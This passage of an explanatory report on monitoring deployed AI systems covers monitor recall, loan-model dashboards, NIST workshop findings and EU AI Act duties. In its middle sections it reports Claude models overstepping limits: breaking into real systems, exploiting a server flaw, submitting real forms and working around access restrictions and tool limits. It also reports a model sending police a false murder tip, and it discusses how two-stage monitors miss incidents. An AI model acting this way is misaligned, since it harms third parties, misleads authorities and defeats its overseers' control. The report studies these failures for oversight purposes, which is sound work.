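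Reviewers who see ten false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss the real ones too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged training tasks that rewarded cheating or were broken, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't attribute the mistakes to fatigue. It has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

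Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. If a monitor caught only half of 100 harmful conversations, the other 50 would be among nearly a million it hadn't flagged, and a random review of 1,000 of those would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one. Owners therefore plant test cases and count how many the monitor catches. Planted cases tend to resemble harms the owner already knows about, and models may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

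To cut false alarms, monitoring systems usually scan everything with a fast filter, then have a slower, more accurate model review what it flags. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a very large search of this kind. During security tests, Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

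Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found the set in August while preparing files for an outside review.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

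This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to measure recall. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four before it started searching, which probably influenced what it looked for. The second stage also can't review anything the first has filtered out. If each stage has 90% recall and they miss incidents independently, the whole search catches 81%.

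### The unintended actions of 2026

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more incidents, some of which involved websites run by US government agencies. Claude models had done four kinds of things that Anthropic hadn't intended:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites
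- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the incidents much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it couldn't complete a task as given, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The bank agent's search for a password follows the same pattern, and it would improve the agent's results on a chart of completed tasks.

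The best-documented case is a false murder tip. On 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model filled in the form, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect.

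Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though by these dates detection took 72 days and reporting nine, almost twelve weeks in total. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator spent time on it.

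The slow detection fits a weakness that Anthropic had described on 31 August, before it found the tip. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of test transcripts. If a review covers 5% of transcripts, it has a 95% chance of missing a single incident. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare faults, although it works well for estimating how often common ones occur.

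More coverage might not have been enough. According to Bot Mutiny, the test's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not filling in and sending forms. A judge that compared the trace with these rules could reasonably have passed it. Checking whether the submitted text was true would have been more likely to expose the problem, because the claim about a description had no basis in the page.

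A review after the fact can find a false tip but can't stop it from being sent. For its security tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. After the October findings, it also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Cutting off access is workable in a test, but the bank's agent needs outside systems to do its job.

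User feedback gave no warning either. No user could have complained about the tip, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Even an officer who had read it would have had no reason to suspect that an AI model wrote it, and wouldn't have known which company to contact. If the bank's agent writes to employers to confirm applicants' incomes, each message should state that an automated system wrote it and give an address for complaints. Otherwise the employers, who are best placed to notice a false statement, have no way to report it to the owner.

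## What a dashboard can prove to auditors, regulators and the public

Suppose a financial supervisor asks the bank how it knows its loan model is sound, and the bank shows a dashboard on which every panel is green. The bank could use this to support any of three claims: that it is monitoring the model, that certain measured quantities are within their limits, or that the model behaves well. Each claim needs different evidence, and a dashboard rarely contains enough to show that the model behaves well.

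### That the owner is watching

A green panel shows that some software ran, but not whether anyone would have acted on a red one. To find that out, an auditor needs a record of what happened after each alert: who opened it, what they checked, what they decided and which model version ran afterwards. The auditor could pick twenty of last year's alerts at random and follow each one to a decision. If the team closed fifteen of them within minutes as "seasonal variation", it was probably clearing a queue rather than investigating.

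The record should also include the runs that found nothing. Otherwise, if the monitoring job crashed in August and nobody noticed, the dashboard would show no alerts for that month, just as it would if the job had run and found no problems.

Proof that a company monitors its model does not show that the company catches the model's failures. Anthropic was monitoring its tests when a Claude model sent the police a false murder tip, but it took 72 days to find the tip.

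### That a quantity is within limits

"The stability index for applicants' age stayed below 0.2 all year" is a precise claim that an outsider can check. To recompute the index, an auditor needs the live data, the reference data and the age bins. The auditor also needs to know which applications the calculation left out and when the bank chose the threshold, because a threshold chosen after the results are in proves nothing.

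A correct figure can still mislead. In the FMMO experiments, one group's false positive rate almost doubled while age stayed out of the top five inputs ranked by SHAP.

### That the model behaves well

To support this claim, the bank has to define good behaviour and then measure it. User ratings and usage figures can look good even when a model behaves badly, as OpenAI's did for the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The bank also needs ground-truth labels, which take two years for accepted applicants and never arrive for rejected ones. In the model's first year, the bank can honestly make only narrower claims. For example, it could report that reviewers compared a random sample of applications with the payslips and found the recorded income correct in 98% of them.

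The sample also has to cover small groups. If reviewers check $n$ random decisions and find no serious errors, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 300 decisions, $p$ is about 1%, or 30 of the bank's 3,000 applications a month. But self-employed people make up 5% of applicants, so only about 15 of the 300 decisions concern them, and for 15 decisions $p$ is 18%. Even if the review finds no serious errors, nearly one in five decisions about the self-employed could still contain one. To lower that figure to 1%, reviewers would have to check 300 self-employed applicants, the number who apply in two months.

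### What practitioners told NIST

Many organisations lack evidence of this kind, judging by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 people at a larger event. (The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.)

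Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The last column below applies these categories to the loan model.

| Category | Question | Panels on the bank's dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift, attributions, performance |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Service health |
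| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Attributions, in part |
| Security | Is it safe from attacks and misuse? | None |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | None |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | None |

Five green panels therefore cover two categories and part of a third.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Attendees said people in the field don't think enough about the feedback loop between humans and AI systems, and asked how to bring public input into monitoring and customers' feedback into fine-tuning.

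They were also unsure what to do with an alarm. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a finding. Some doubted that owners could be trusted to monitor their own compliance: "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

These are the opinions of workshop participants, so they show which problems practitioners recognise but not how common those problems are. The report also focuses on generative AI, and its literature search ended in June 2025. Still, the earlier interviews with people who monitor models also found that there was often no plan for what to do after an alarm.

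### Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect

Workshop attendees named two further problems that affect which numbers appear on a dashboard. One is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

Suppose the share of applicants under 30 rises by five percentage points a month, from 20% to 50% over six months. Measured against the original reference data, the stability index reaches 0.42, more than twice the usual threshold. Management then makes "months without a drift alert" part of the team's annual review. A team member suggests comparing each month with the one before, which is a reasonable way to detect sudden faults. With that comparison, the index never rises above 0.015, so the alerts stop.

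The applicants have changed just as much as before, and nobody has lied. But a low index, once fair evidence of a stable applicant pool, now mostly reflects the choice of reference data. The bank could keep the original comparison on the dashboard next to the new one and have someone outside the team approve changes to either. An auditor should ask for the history of those changes along with the charts.

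The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data are easy to get, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The bank can chart response times, drift in eleven inputs and attributions by age group because its logs already contain the data. It can't chart the reliable borrowers whom the model wrongly rejected, or compare applicants of different ethnic origins, because it lacks the data. A supervisor who sees forty green charts, several of them about age, could easily conclude that the bank has checked the model thoroughly for discrimination.

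Privacy law is one reason why such data are missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, makes them somewhat easier to use. Companies may process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The new provision doesn't oblige companies to look for bias if they merely use a high-risk system, so some of them will probably leave this part of the dashboard blank.

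### Duties under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's credit. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and releases it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both. If a bank buys the model from a software company, and only that company can retrain it, the company is the provider and the model owner, and the bank is the deployer.

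*Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. For serious cases, the Act therefore supplies the plan that the NIST workshops found missing. The people who oversee the system must also have the authority to do it, so a bank couldn't give the job to an analyst whose warnings are ignored.

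Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for the loan model, whose outcomes take two years to appear. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial-services law, and it keeps the logs under that law too.

The provider needs a system for monitoring the product after release (post-market monitoring), with a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the provider must also promptly report serious incidents to the national authority. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* adds that, under the draft guidance, financial firms must file these extra reports only for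 incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals.

Discrimination of that kind is hard to recognise as an incident. A crash happens at a particular moment, but a model that gives one group slightly worse scores produces thousands of decisions that each look normal. The bank can report it only if somebody has compared the groups.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a loan application, a list of SHAP values would not be enough, because it describes the score but not how the loan officer used it.

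Opinions differ on how much this right will achieve. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without an explanation. An AlgoSoc commentary predicts that the practical effect will be limited, because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems. The right is also limited as an aid to monitoring, because Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to tell the provider what it learns when an applicant disputes the explanation. A bank that wants this feedback to reach the people who can retrain the model has to arrange that itself.

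### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed much of what concerns high-risk systems.

| Duty | Who must do it | Formal start |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use, inform the provider and authorities | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Post-market monitoring | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
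| Report serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain decisions to affected people | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The last three dates, for post-market monitoring, incident reporting and the right to an explanation, are misleading. The chapter containing these provisions kept the general date, but all three concern high-risk systems. In the amendments, the European Union postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out the requirements for them, so those sections don't apply yet.

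The Act also has a transitional rule for high-risk systems released before the postponed date. The Act binds the companies involved only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Taken literally, this rule covers every credit-scoring model now in use, so the three duties seem to have no practical force for those models yet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also listed monitoring and incident reporting among the delayed rules when the EU's lawmakers reached their provisional deal.

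If the bank releases its loan model before December 2027 and then doesn't change its design, these duties may never apply to it. The amended rule doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. If it does, a bank could have a legal reason to keep an ageing model in service. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

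Much of the guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the post-market monitoring plan. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had not issued its final guidance on incident reports by July 2026, and several countries had yet to appoint their supervisory authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that those authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August, but enforcement cannot begin in a country that has not yet set up its authority.

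### Access for auditors

An auditor who sees only the dashboard is checking the model owner's work with the owner's figures. This matters most for explanations, because the party that produces an explanation can make it look acceptable. To test an explanation, the auditor must be able to run the model on altered records.

Even that isn't enough for some faults. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The loan model could have a comparable fault in its training labels, and an auditor who could only submit test applications might never find it.

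Owners may refuse auditors access because logs contain personal data that they may not be allowed to share without consent, and because details of the model may be trade secrets. Some also fear being sued over what an auditor finds. Supervised access on the owner's premises would address some of these concerns, since the auditor could run tests without taking records away. It would not address another complaint from the workshops, that outside evaluations are often one-off events. If the bank retrains its model three months after an audit, the audit is weak evidence about the new version.

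The EU's amendments allow the Commission's AI Office to appoint independent auditors and to order companies to open their systems to it and explain them. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Banks' systems are generally exempt where financial supervisors already oversee them. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. This does not give them a right to test the model, so they would still depend on others for the evidence that an applicant most needs.

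### What a dashboard adds to an audit

An auditor with good access can learn things about a model that no dashboard shows, but only for the period of the audit. A dashboard produces a continuous record. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by its models in August 2026, it found one from January because it still had the transcripts. An owner who starts keeping records after the first complaint can't check whether the fault is new.

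Dashboards also detect some faults much sooner than annual audits do. If an income feed breaks at a random point in the year, even an annual audit that misses nothing finds the fault six months later on average. A weekly drift check could find it within days. This advantage disappears for concept drift, but broken feeds are common enough to justify the charts.

The record is also useful when people disagree about the model. Suppose an association of self-employed workers complains in April that the bank has treated its members worse since the new year. If the bank has stored every score with its inputs, model version, explanation and final decision, both sides can examine the same 450 or so applications. An auditor can rerun them on last year's model and see whether the scores differ. If they do, the new version caused at least part of the change. If they don't, the association can still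 ask whether the income data were right, and the bank can't choose which records to use in its answer.
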